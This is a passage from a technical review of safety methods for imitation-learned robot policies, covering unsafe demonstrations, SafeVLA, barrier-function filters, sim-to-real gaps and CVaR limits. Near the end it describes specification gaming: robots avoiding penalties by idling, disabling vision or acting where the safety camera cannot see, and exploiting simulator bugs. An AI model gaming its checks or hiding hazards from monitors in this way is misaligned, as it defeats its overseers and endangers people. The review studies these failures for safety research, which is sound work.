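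The task or the safety rule may sometimes be responsible for violations. Fan and colleagues scored successful runs on 58 tasks and found 26 on which every policy sometimes broke a rule. On one of these, moving something from a drawer to a counter, every successful run broke a rule. That task may be nearly impossible without the contact that the rule forbids. But if the policies learned from similar demonstrations, they could also have copied the violations.

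A more direct test is to change the demonstrations and keep the training method the same. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, did this with a simulator that gives every object a health score from 0 to 100. Excessive force, heat or liquid lowers the score. People demonstrated five household tasks by remote control, some of the time with the health scores on screen. Balaji and colleagues then trained the same kind of imitation policy on five versions of the data:

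- all the demonstrations
- only those recorded with the health display
- only those recorded without it
- all the demonstrations except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all the demonstrations minus the individual steps that led to damage.

Policies trained on all the data, or on demonstrations without the display, often finished the task but damaged something along the way. The policy trained on all the data wiped the countertop successfully in every run, but safely in only 35% of them. The other three versions of the data produced much safer policies.

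A real Franka arm then ran two of the policies for each of two tasks, putting a cereal box on a shelf and pouring water near a laptop. Over 20 runs, the policies trained on demonstrations without the display behaved unsafely 75% of the time, for example by knocking over fragile objects or wetting the laptop, compared with 15% for those trained on the filtered demonstrations. Task completion was similar, at 70% and 75% respectively.

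This is the best evidence that robots copy unsafe handling from demonstrations. Poor vision probably doesn't explain the difference, because both policies received object positions as numbers and didn't have to find them in camera images. Drift is harder to rule out, because the filtered data included demonstrations recorded with the display, which may have covered different situations as well as being more careful. Each task also had its own policy, so the policies were much narrower than a VLA.

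*MobileH2R* (2025) found a smaller effect with a mobile robot that takes objects from people's hands. When the demonstrations no longer included planning around future obstacles, the trained policy's rate of contact with the person rose from 10.9% to 16.1%.

However, safe demonstrations don't guarantee a safe VLA. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four VLAs on 8,000 simulated demonstrations of household tasks. They kept only demonstrations that passed the automatic safety check they later used to test the models. The fine-tuned models still broke a safety rule in 21% to 42% of the runs in which they touched a relevant object. These violations can't have come from the new demonstrations. They may reflect unsafe behavior learned in earlier training, but drift and clumsy handling are equally plausible causes.

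Before fine-tuning, three of the models seemed safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those safe runs they never touched a relevant object. In runs where it did touch one, π0.5 broke a rule 54% of the time before fine-tuning and 21% afterwards.

Peng and colleagues provide 40 demonstrations per task and found that adding more of the same kind did not close the gap. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports that another VLA collided less often when trained on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50. That would make sense if some collisions came from drift, since a larger set covers more situations.

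### What is in the robot datasets?

No published audit seems to count unsafe handling in a large collection of real-robot demonstrations. Researchers have audited such data for other faults. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a way to find recordings in which the robot doesn't follow the written instruction. A recording labelled "bring the knife" would pass if the robot brought the knife, even with the blade pointing at a person.

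*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) uses 6,000 recordings from DROID, a large collection of real-robot data, as safe examples and pairs them with 6,000 artificially generated unsafe versions. The hazards include injuring a hand, starting a fire and making something fall. A model can learn from these pairs what danger looks like, but the pairs don't measure how often DROID's operators handled objects unsafely.

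A small audit would probably catch common habits but could easily miss rare ones. If someone watched 300 randomly chosen recordings and saw nobody point a knife at anyone, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, or almost 10,000 recordings in a collection of a million. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends that new datasets deliberately record hazards, near-misses and "unsafe successes", which are runs that complete the task dangerously. Such labels would let designers filter the data as Balaji and colleagues did, without needing a simulator to measure the damage.

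### Does the safer behaviour carry over to new scenes?

Fine-tuning changes a network only in response to the situations the robot practises. If a robot learns in simulated kitchens not to carry a knife blade first, the change will carry over to a workshop only to the extent that the network processes the two scenes similarly. If it processes them differently, the robot may still do what it learned from the demonstrations. Suppose practice reduces blade-first carrying from 30% of trips to 1% in scenes like the training kitchens, but only to 20% elsewhere. If a fifth of the robot's trips take place elsewhere, it will carry the knife blade first on 4.8% of all trips, nearly five times the rate the designer measured in training.

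One of Balaji and colleagues' experiments shows how a copied behaviour can remain available after safety training. Their shelving policy turns random noise into a movement. They left this policy unchanged and used a damage penalty to train a second component that chooses the noise. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%, but the original policy could still produce every dangerous movement it had learned, and these movements would return if the noise were again chosen at random. SafeVLA changes the network's weights, so it could alter the copied behaviour itself, but its objective doesn't require that behaviour to disappear in scenes it never practises.

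Zhang and colleagues found that training in less varied scenes made the model less safe and less successful. When they trained it in simple one-room scenes without the dangerous features, its cost was 5.0 instead of 1.9 and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. The higher cost fits the idea that the safer behaviour depends on the training scenes, though the lower success rate suggests that the model also became worse at navigating.

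With the full range of practice scenes, the safety gains carried over well to several new conditions:

| Test | Cost, SPOC | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test of finding objects | 13.5 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| New types of scene, such as shops and hospitals | 14.4 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Instructions reworded with synonyms | 11.4 | 41.5 | 2.5 |
| Unfamiliar goals at which every model fails | 14.6 | 71.7 | 2.2 |

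The last row is especially encouraging because SafeVLA stayed fairly safe even when it could not do the task. It tended to explore cautiously for a while and then mostly stop moving.

Changes in appearance caused more trouble. In the object-finding task, the cap was about 2.3 violations per run, but SafeVLA committed between 2.5 and 3.2 when colours, lighting or materials changed, or all three at once. In the fetch task, new colours raised its violations to 15.3 per run, slightly more than SPOC's under normal conditions, although SafeVLA still completed the task far more often. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) similarly objects that this kind of training provides no hard constraint outside the scenarios it covers.

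Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SafeVLA had learned to avoid dangers beyond the five categories it was trained on. GPT-4 suggested five new categories, including getting stuck in doorways and hitting walls. SafeVLA had 0.5 violations per run in these, compared with 9.6 for SPOC. But the original categories covered at least 95% of the violations in each new one, so the test provides little evidence about dangers that the original safety costs missed.

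New instructions can also make a safe skill dangerous. In tests on a real robot, *HazardArena* (2026) fine-tuned another VLA, π0, on safe tasks alone and then gave it instructions for matching hazardous tasks. The model completed 39.6% of the hazardous tasks and 46.0% of the safe ones. It could do this without any dangerous demonstrations because the movements for a safe handover also work for an unsafe one. After training that included examples of refusal, it completed 0.4% of the hazardous tasks and 47.4% of the safe ones.

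There is much less evidence on whether the effects of SafeVLA's own training carry over to real robots. Zhang and colleagues ran the policy on a two-armed robot that had to pick up an object, and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They give no success rate or safety cost for this test and don't compare the policy with the original imitation model. The robot also used separate software to turn camera images into object positions, so the test doesn't show whether the policy would still behave more safely if it had to interpret real images itself.

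## Blocking dangerous actions instead of penalising them

SafeVLA learned to be safer through practice, so its improvement depended partly on the scenes it practised in. A safety filter instead blocks dangerous actions while the robot runs, without changing the policy. It needs no penalty weight, and it can block a dangerous action however often the expert demonstrated it. But the designer needs a model of the hazard and of how the robot moves, and the robot may be unable to finish the task after the filter intervenes.

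### A robot approaching a wall

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which gives each situation a score $h(s)$ that must not fall below zero. For a robot driving straight at a wall, $h$ can be the remaining distance in metres, minus a safety margin. A filter that did nothing until $h$ reached zero would act too late, so the barrier condition limits how fast the score may fall:

$$\frac{h(s') - h(s)}{\Delta t} + \alpha\,h(s) \ge 0.$$

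Here $s'$ is the next situation, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. At speed $v$, the distance shrinks by $v\,\Delta t$ per step, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s from two metres away, but only up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre away.

If the policy always proposes 1 m/s, the filter does nothing until the last metre and then lowers the speed at every step. With five steps per second, the robot covers at most a fifth of the remaining distance in each step, so it never crosses the line. When actions have several dimensions, a filter can look for the permitted action closest to the proposed one, as in *Intervention-Robust VLA*.

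This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot moving at 3 m/s reaches the speed limit three metres from the wall, but if it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 4.5 metres to stop. The score must then account for speed as well as distance.

### SECURE: learning the barrier from examples

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, wanted people without robotics training to be able to define a barrier by example. In their method, SECURE, every situation in the task demonstrations counts as safe. People also provide nearly dangerous situations, for instance by moving an arm close to a stationary robot that is holding a knife. A neural network learns $h$ by minimising

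$$\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(-h(s),\,0) + \sum_{\text{nearly dangerous}} \max(h(s),\,0),$$

which penalises negative scores for safe situations and positive scores for nearly dangerous ones. Because the boundary lies a little before the real danger, nobody has to demonstrate an injury.

SECURE then uses the learned barrier to block unsafe actions from a policy trained with AIRL. It samples a batch of actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and discards those that break the barrier condition. It executes the average of the rest, or the safe action closest to that average if the average is unsafe. If the batch contains too few safe actions, SECURE samples another with more variation.

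Yang and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that cut tofu while a camera tracked a person's arm nearby. They guided the robot through five cuts and replayed each one twice, once with the person's arm out of the way and once with it in the way. When it was in the way, they paused the robot until the person's arm had moved. They then ran each method for ten episodes.

| Method | Episodes completed | Dangerous episodes |
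|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 7 | 10 |
| AIRL | 8 | 10 |
| SECURE | 9 | 0 |

The paper reports that SECURE improved task completion by 12.5%, from eight successes in ten episodes to nine. That difference is too small to show that SECURE does the task better. The safety result is much stronger. If SECURE and AIRL were equally dangerous, a split as extreme as ten unsafe episodes to none would occur about once in 90,000 experiments. But ten episodes without an unsafe cut can't show that unsafe cuts are rare, because the 95% upper confidence bound on their true rate is 26%.

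The demonstrations included pauses for the arm, and cloning and AIRL were dangerous because they failed to learn them. A dangerous habit in the demonstrations would be harder for SECURE to correct, because SECURE labels everything in them as safe. If the person in the kitchen always carries the knife blade-first, the barrier learns to allow it. If that person also marks a forward-pointing blade as nearly dangerous, the two labels conflict, and the loss is smallest when $h$ is zero, on the boundary. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations containing undesirable behaviour would break their assumption. Someone would have to remove those runs from the safe set, though the policy could still learn the task from them.

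In a simulated task where a car has to avoid 16 others, SECURE reduced dangerous runs from AIRL's 75.4% to 4.2%, with about the same success rate. In another simulated task, where a robot arm has to push a tall block without toppling it, SECURE eliminated the falls and raised success from 52.9% to 96.6%. So a shield can also raise the success rate when the dangerous event itself makes the task fail.

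But the learned barrier makes mistakes. In a test where the correct barrier was known, it classified 4.1% of unsafe situations as safe. When Yang and colleagues trained the barrier for the car task with only one unsafe example for every four safe ones, it classified every unsafe situation as safe, and the collision rate rose to 73.7%, about the same as with no shield. They describe SECURE's assurances as empirical rather than absolute.

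### Fail-Safe GAIL: always keeping a way out

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) adds a *safety layer* to GAIL as the last stage of the policy. Safe actions are identified using knowledge of how vehicles move instead of examples. An action counts as safe if it leaves the car a fallback manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop or a swerve, that avoids a collision whatever the other cars do within assumed limits on speed and acceleration.

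Let $d(s)$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle with the sign flipped, so that a positive value means a collision. The score for an action is

$$w(s,a) = \min_{\text{fallbacks}}\;\max_{\text{other cars}}\;\max_{\text{future steps}}\; d.$$

The two maxima give the worst moment under the worst behaviour by the other cars, and the minimum selects the best fallback. The action is safe if $w \le 0$.

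The car can choose from infinitely many combinations of forward and sideways acceleration, so Geiger and Straehle divide them into boxes. In one version, they check the action at the centre of each box and use a limit on how quickly $w$ can change between actions. If the central action leaves three metres of clearance and no other action in the box can reduce this by more than two metres, the whole box is safe. The method may reject some safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as the assumed limits are correct.

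The layer leaves a proposed action unchanged if it is in a safe box. Otherwise, it shifts and rescales the unsafe box onto the nearest safe one. GAIL can still train the policy because it can calculate how likely each executed action was and how that likelihood depends on the network's weights. If the layer sent all unsafe proposals to one safe action, their probability would pile up at a single point and the calculation would break down. Moving whole boxes keeps it spread out, and the probability density of an executed action is a sum over the proposals that lead to it:

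$$p_{\text{executed}}(a) = \sum_k \left|\det J_k(a)\right|\; p_{\text{proposed}}\big(g_k^{-1}(a)\big).$$

Here $g_k$ is the mapping for box $k$, and the determinant corrects for any stretching. If the boxes are the same size, the correction is 1. Then, if a safe action has a density of 0.5 and the layer moves an unsafe action with a density of 0.2 onto it, the executed action has a density of 0.7.

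The car also stores its latest safe fallback and carries it out if it can't find a safe box at a later step. So if its first action is safe and the other cars stay within the assumed limits, the car stays safe for the whole run.

Such a layer can block tailgating, which neither RAIL nor BC-SAC penalised, but whether it does depends on the braking and reaction limits the designer assumes. Suppose the car ahead can brake at 9 m/s², while the follower can brake at only 7 m/s² and reacts after 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the follower needs a gap of about 5.8 metres, so the layer would block following at four metres. If the designer assumed equal brakes and no delay, the layer would allow the four-metre gap.

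### Why it helps to train with the layer

Training without the layer and adding it afterwards would be easier, but the policy might then face situations it had never learned to handle. In Geiger and Straehle's example, a car follows another at a constant distance. Very occasionally, the imitator drifts too close, but it has learned to drop back. The added layer blocks the close approach and sends the car onto the hard shoulder. The policy has never driven there, so it never gets back onto the road.

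Suppose this drift has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each step. On average, the car spends about half a step of a 100-step run on the hard shoulder and about 48 steps of a 1,000-step run, so making the run ten times as long increases the time on the shoulder nearly a hundredfold. A policy that trained with the layer could learn to return to the road. If that took ten steps, the car would spend an average of 0.1 steps on the shoulder in the short run and one step in the long run.

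Geiger and Straehle prove a general version of this. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ the total variation distance between the imitator and the expert after training, and $M$ the most the imitator can lose in one step under the expert's objective. If the layer is present during training, the total loss is at most $2\varepsilon T M$, which grows linearly with the length of the run. If the layer is added only at test time, the loss can grow with $\varepsilon T^2 M$ until the car is in the wrong place for most of the run.

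The proof assumes that the expert always acts safely and that the layer changes only actions the expert never takes. Geiger and Straehle argue that training with the layer would have an even larger advantage if the expert were unsafe. The linear bound would then be less useful, because a safe policy can't match a dangerous expert closely enough to make $\varepsilon$ small. GAIL's discriminator may also favour the dangerous actions, as it does when they are penalised, but the layer would still prevent the policy from executing them.

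They tested the method on about 1,500 car trajectories that drones had recorded over a motorway. They replaced one driver at a time while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. The table gives results for a simple policy, then a more flexible one. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's position over four seconds.

| Method | Crashed or left the road | Path error compared with GAIL |
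|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 13%, 11% | – |
| RAIL | 22%, 11% | 2%, 20% higher |
| Layer at test time only | 0%, 0% | 28%, 34% higher |
| Layer in training and testing | 0%, 0% | 28%, 30% higher |

RAIL was no safer than plain GAIL here despite its collision penalty, which Geiger and Straehle suggest may be due to the small dataset. The safety layer prevented every crash, but the cars followed the human drivers less closely. Training with the layer improved the path error only slightly over adding it after training, possibly because four seconds is too short for the quadratic growth in error to matter.

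The test was also easier than real traffic. Geiger and Straehle removed starting positions that were already unsafe and ignored other cars once they were behind the simulated car. Computing one safe set took about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 42 metres, though they expect better code to be much faster. Their grid works only for actions with few dimensions. For a robot arm with seven joints, a grid with ten divisions per joint would have ten million boxes to check.

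### SAFE-GIL: recording recoveries from danger

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) changes how people collect the demonstrations and then uses ordinary cloning. While the expert controls the robot, a program pushes it towards danger. For each position, the program calculates how close the robot would come to an accident if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance, then pushes the robot towards positions where that distance is smaller.

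The robot executes the expert's action plus the push, but the recording contains only the expert's action. This solves the problem that made Pomerleau give up on deliberate swerves for ALVINN.

In a simulated navigation task, a policy trained with pushes of up to 20% of the steering range collided in 19% of runs. One trained with pushes of up to 60% collided in 7%, although its safe runs scored about 6% worse on the expert's objective. Random pushes of various kinds didn't improve safety. Ciftci and colleagues also trained a small quadrotor on a person's flights between obstacles and tested it five times in each of four layouts. It crashed in 11 of 20 flights after ordinary cloning and in none after SAFE-GIL. With only 20 flights, the true crash rate after SAFE-GIL could still be as high as 14%.

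These results are about drift. SAFE-GIL reaches dangerous situations that ordinary demonstrations miss and records what a careful expert does there. If the expert is dangerous by habit, SAFE-GIL records more examples of the habit. Suppose the program pushes the robot's hand towards a bystander in the kitchen. The person would pull the hand back to its usual position with the blade still pointing forward, and the robot would learn to do the same. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) state this assumption in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, where they write that training methods that reduce drift lower the risk of unsafe behaviour only if the demonstrations are safe.

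The push can also create danger during recording, and if it is too strong, the expert may fail to recover. The original calculation becomes impractical beyond five or six dimensions, so Qiu and colleagues replace it with simulated rollouts, which also work for a four-legged robot.

### Filters compared with safety rewards

A filter can work even when the expert is always dangerous, whereas a safety reward may fail completely in that case under KL(agent, expert). The filter's guarantee applies to each action, while a safety reward or cost cap usually controls an average. But the guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the hazard and the robot's motion.

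Ciftci and colleagues also tried a filter on the quadrotor after ordinary cloning. It prevented all crashes in the simplest layout, but 40% of flights in a harder one still ended in a crash. The filter's model assumed the quadrotor could tilt instantly, but the real machine responded with a delay. When they simulated the same flight without the delay, the filter kept the quadrotor safe. Another filter, which estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, intervened too little and too late.

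A trained policy can learn about delays from practice without anyone modelling them, as long as the simulator or robot includes them. It also doesn't need to compute a safe set at every step. But if the hazard can be written down, a filter is easier to change because the policy doesn't need retraining. However, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) argue in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that most filters handle only particular constraints and must be redesigned or relearned when the requirements change. Their filter accepts written constraints, but it transferred only partially to new ones.

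Blocking dangerous actions can also stop a robot from completing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that stopped a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped it from lifting the bag. The same could happen in the kitchen if every demonstration showed the knife being carried blade-first. The filter would block the only way the policy knew to carry the knife, and the closest permitted action might be to stand still. A safety reward encourages the robot to discover the handle-first movement during practice.

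### Using both

The two approaches can compensate for each other's failures. Suppose a filter misses 2% of dangerous trips at random. If the policy carries the knife blade-first on every trip, 2% of trips are still dangerous, and the chance of at least one dangerous trip in twenty is 33%. If a safety reward has already reduced blade-first carrying to 5.5% of trips, only about 0.1% are still dangerous after filtering, and the chance over twenty trips falls to about 2%. The improvement would be smaller if both approaches used the same faulty definition of danger, because the filter would then miss the same cases that training failed to correct.

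A reward that depends on executed actions may teach the policy very little while a filter is running. When the filter blocks a dangerous action, the penalty stays at zero, so training does not discourage the policy from proposing that action again. Fail-Safe GAIL has the same weakness because its discriminator receives only the actions that the safety layer lets through, so the policy may be unsafe without the layer. To improve the policy itself, a designer could penalise the dangerous actions it proposes or every intervention by the filter.

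Better demonstrations can also help a policy continue after an intervention. In the runway task, adding a filter to a SAFE-GIL policy reduced failures further with little loss of performance. *Intervention-Robust VLA* takes a simpler approach for vision-language-action models, in which people demonstrate the task along several routes, such as curved ones or ones further to the left or right, without increasing the total number of demonstrations. If the filter pushes the robot off its usual route, its new position is then more likely to resemble one in the demonstrations. On a real robot arm, combining these demonstrations with the filter led to safe completion of up to 90% of runs, compared with 0% for ordinary policies. The filter still needs information about what to avoid, because the extra routes teach the robot only how to finish the task.

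## What a safety term cannot cover on a real robot

Researchers have tested most safety rewards and cost caps in simulators, where the designer knows every hazard, the software records every contact and accidents hurt nobody. On a real robot, a safety term covers only the hazards that someone has thought of and a sensor can detect, and training the robot around those hazards can injure people.

### Dangers that nobody listed

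If a robot holds a hot pan over a child's head, a penalty on collisions stays at zero because nothing has touched the child. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate the general problem with the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who foresees this can penalise it, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such accident. Damage that the objective leaves out doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot may do a lot of it for a tiny gain in the task.

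Imitation gives a robot no reason to start holding pans over children if the person it copies never did, so the safety term only has to cover that person's bad habits. This protection weakens when later training drops the imitation reward, as SafeVLA's does.

Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising any change to the environment. The simplest version measures how different the room is from its starting state, but a robot trained this way would also try to stop people from changing the room. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. Either version would also not discourage holding the pan over the child, because this changes nothing unless the pan spills.

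Another of their suggestions, which suits the pan better, is to penalise the robot for getting into a position where it could easily do harm, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The potential for harm is hard to measure, though. One candidate, *empowerment*, measures how precisely the robot can control its surroundings, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only a single yes-or-no choice.

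A more practical reply is to list more hazards. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tests vision-language-action models on 13 categories of hazard, including using excessive force, getting too close to heat and doing steps in an unsafe order. According to *LIBERO-Safety*, earlier benchmarks mostly covered simple, inanimate obstacles on a table. But even a heat category would cover the pan only if its rule measured the pan's distance from people.

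Designers can also test for gaps by deliberately leaving some hazards out of the cost. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) does this in a small simulated world containing a box. The agent's reward depends only on reaching a goal, while a separate performance score subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

### Dangers that the robot cannot sense

A simulator can calculate the safety term from the exact position and temperature of every object. A real robot has to estimate these from camera images, distance readings and force sensors. An ordinary camera image doesn't show whether a pan is hot, and a force sensor in the wrist may not detect it when the robot's elbow bumps into someone.

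The robot doesn't always need to sense the cost during training. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that received only small greyscale images, while the simulator calculated the cost from information the policy didn't have. The policy stayed within its cost limit in a simulated task of swinging up and balancing a pole. But a policy still has to recognise a hazard to avoid it. If hot and cold pans look the same, it can only treat them all as hot or risk touching a hot one.

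Sensor readings can also be slightly wrong. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to avoid obstacles using a laser scanner. To check how much small errors could matter, they let each of the policy's inputs be off by up to 0.01, calculated the range of actions the policy might then choose, and tested nine actions from that range for collisions over one step. In 99.1% of the situations they checked, none of the nine led to a collision.

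This check accounts for noise in the scanner's readings but not for an obstacle the scanner misses completely. It also works only for small networks. The paper's network had layers of just 26 units, and checking one situation still took about 2.5 seconds, so the method is far from usable on a vision-language-action model.

### Practising something dangerous

A robot learns from a penalty only by sometimes incurring it. In the kitchen example with a 1% cap, reducing blade-first carrying from 30% of trips to 2% took about 70 rounds of training. With 100 trips per round, the robot would carry the knife blade-first about 370 times during that training. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of *safe exploration* and give the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

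A designer could try to make the robot more careful by overstating the cost during training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) tested this in simulation by adding a fixed amount to the cost estimate. Adding 5 led to more violations of the cost limit than adding 3, so overstating the danger more doesn't always make training safer. The paper's own method adds a cost based on a memory of earlier experience, and in one set of simulated tasks it never exceeded the limit during training. But a robot can still do some dangerous things without exceeding the limit.

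Hundreds of dangerous trips would be unacceptable in a real kitchen, so designers usually simulate them. The penalty then works only as well as the simulation matches the real robot's behavior.

### When the simulator is wrong

Designers often use *domain randomisation*, which varies physical properties such as friction from one simulated run to the next so that the policy doesn't depend on exact values. In the SPiDR experiments, policies trained this way stayed within their safety limits in simulation but far exceeded them on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1.

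One reason a safety term can fail on a real robot is that its limit applies to the average over all the simulated versions. Suppose half the simulated floors have good grip and the robot is never dangerous on them, while the other half are slippery and it is dangerous on 2% of trips. The average is 1%, which meets a 1% cap, but if the real floor is slippery, the robot will be dangerous twice as often as the cap allows.

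SPiDR adds a penalty for uncertainty. At each step of practice, several copies of the simulator with different physical settings predict the result of the same action, and training uses the cost

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \kappa\, v(s,a).$$

Here $v$ measures how much the predictions disagree, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily the disagreement counts. The policy learns to avoid movements whose results are hard to predict. It met the cost limits on both real robots. The race car also did its task better than with domain randomisation alone, because it drove more slowly and overshot the target less. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial, while a rival method with its default settings completed 12% and fell in the rest.

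As et al. prove that the real cost stays within the limit if $\kappa$ is large enough and the simulator's errors are bounded. But the copies can all be wrong in the same way. If none of them includes wet floors, their predictions may agree for a movement that would make the real robot slip. Some evidence suggests that SPiDR can cope with missing effects, since it was the only method to meet the limit in a simulated race-car test where the training simulator left out some relevant physics.

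Another approach uses data from the real robot to work out which simulated version it most resembles. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves that, with a cap of $d$ in training, the real cost is at most

$$d + L_c\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the remaining error in that estimate and $L_c$ limits how fast the cost can change as the environment changes. At the top of a staircase, $L_c$ could be large because a slightly slipperier floor can turn a safe stop into a fall. If the designer knew that the extra term was at most half a percentage point, training to a 0.5% cap would be enough to guarantee 1% in reality.

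He and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of the gap. They trained their policy on a simulated TurtleBot3, then ran it 500 times on a real Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory with the same layout. Collisions rose from 1.7% of runs to 8.0%. They mention sensor noise and delayed movements as difficulties of the real test, and the change of robot may also have contributed.

Their check for small sensor errors found 99.1% of situations safe in simulation and 99.2% in reality. The similar results suggest that the check missed whatever caused the extra collisions, perhaps because it covers only one step ahead and uses a simple model of how the robot moves. They are weaker evidence that the policy kept its safety margins, which is the paper's interpretation.

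### Keeping the cost low the wrong way

A robot can also keep its cost low by not doing the task. Doggo partly did this under LGAIL, and SafeVLA did it when its goals were unfamiliar. Slowing down or stopping may be sensible in a living room, but when Waymo's simulated car, trained without imitation, did so in a junction, it led to a crash.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that many driving rewards penalise crashes too lightly. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published reward functions they could test this way, one of which was for a racing game, seven gave the crash a higher score. They also calculated how high the crash rate could be before each function scored not driving above driving. Even for the strictest function, that rate was about 2,000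 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

Correcting this takes a very large crash penalty. Suppose each completed trip is 10 kilometres long and earns 1 point, and staying parked earns 0. For driving to score better than parking only if the car crashes less than once per million kilometres, the penalty must be about 100,000 points. A beginner that crashes on one trip in ten would then score highest by staying parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or gradually raising the crash penalty from a small value to its full one.

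Imitation can provide that starting policy. If it stays in the objective, it also discourages the robot from doing nothing, as long as the demonstrations often include a safe way to do the task. Suppose the person in the kitchen carries the knife blade-first on 30% of trips, carries it handle-first on 69.9%, and leaves it on the counter on 0.1%. Under KL(agent, expert), a robot with a huge penalty on blade-first carrying leaves the knife on the counter on only 0.14% of trips. But if the person carries it blade-first on 99.8% of trips and does each of the other two on 0.1%, a robot with the same penalty leaves it on the counter half the time.

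The robot could also avoid the penalty by hiding the hazard from the sensor. Amodei and colleagues describe a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it disables its vision. A kitchen robot could do something similar by carrying the knife blade-first only where the safety camera can't see it. If that saved time and the robot had only a task reward and the penalty, the best policy would do it on every trip. Imitation keeps the robot closer to the person's habits, so under KL(agent, expert) these undetected blade-first trips would become only slightly more common, as they did when the cost missed people behind the robot.

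Agents can also exploit errors in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes about simulated evolution, including some in which evolution exploited previously unknown software bugs. A robot that learned to touch people in ways the simulator didn't register as contact would receive a low safety penalty in training but could still hurt people in reality.

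Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes of this kind in the driving research, perhaps because designers had noticed them and adjusted the rewards. They propose eight checks, including one for whether the reward encourages bad behaviour that the policy has learned. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method of checking driving rewards, and describes that check as impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving.

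### Average cost and rare accidents

Suppose two robots each make 1,000 trips with a knife. The first nudges someone with the handle on 100 trips, at a cost of 1 each time. The second seriously injures someone on one trip, at a cost of 100, and makes the other 999 perfectly. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per trip, so a cap of 0.1 allows both.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst runs, for example the worst 1%, can distinguish them. On its worst ten trips, the first robot has an average cost of 1, while the second averages 10. Over the worst 10% of trips, both average 1, so a designer worried about a one-in-a-thousand injury has to look at a small enough share of runs.

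Lacotte and colleagues' version of GAIL requires the agent to match or beat the expert's risk profile, and uses CVaR to measure the bad outcomes. Nobody has to specify a cost function, because the discriminator searches for one on which the agent does worse than the expert, both on average and in the worst runs.

They prove that ordinary imitation doesn't ensure this. If the agent's occupancy measure differs from the expert's by $\delta$ in Wasserstein distance, their CVaRs over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs can differ by $\delta/\alpha$ or more. For the worst 1% of runs, that is $100\delta$. The difference can be this large because all of the mismatch can fall in a few bad runs.

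In a simulated pole-balancing task with random disturbances, GAIL scored 89% as well as the expert on average but only 37% as well in the worst 30% of runs. The risk-sensitive version scored 96% and 71%. With a swinging pendulum it was barely better than GAIL, and both did much worse than the expert. The method also needs more data, since it can learn about the worst outcomes only from the bad runs, and Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for each task. The scores measured task performance, so the experiments don't show whether the method would prevent injuries.

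The simulated tests by He and colleagues compared limits on average cost with limits on CVaR more directly. These policies learned from reward and cost, without demonstrations:

| Method | What the limit applies to | Average cost | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | no limit | – | 15.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average | 3.52 | 36.0% |
| RCPO | average | 1.17 | 4.0% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 1.79 | 12.0% |
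| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 3.22 | 24.0% |
| VIA, their own method | CVaR | 1.52 | 1.7% |

RCPO had the lowest average cost but not the fewest collisions, although the difference between it and VIA is within the variation between training runs. The table doesn't show that limiting CVaR is generally safer, because RCPO collided less often than two of the three methods that limit it. Changing VIA alone gives better evidence, because collisions rose to 10% when its limit applied to the worst half of runs instead of the worst tenth.

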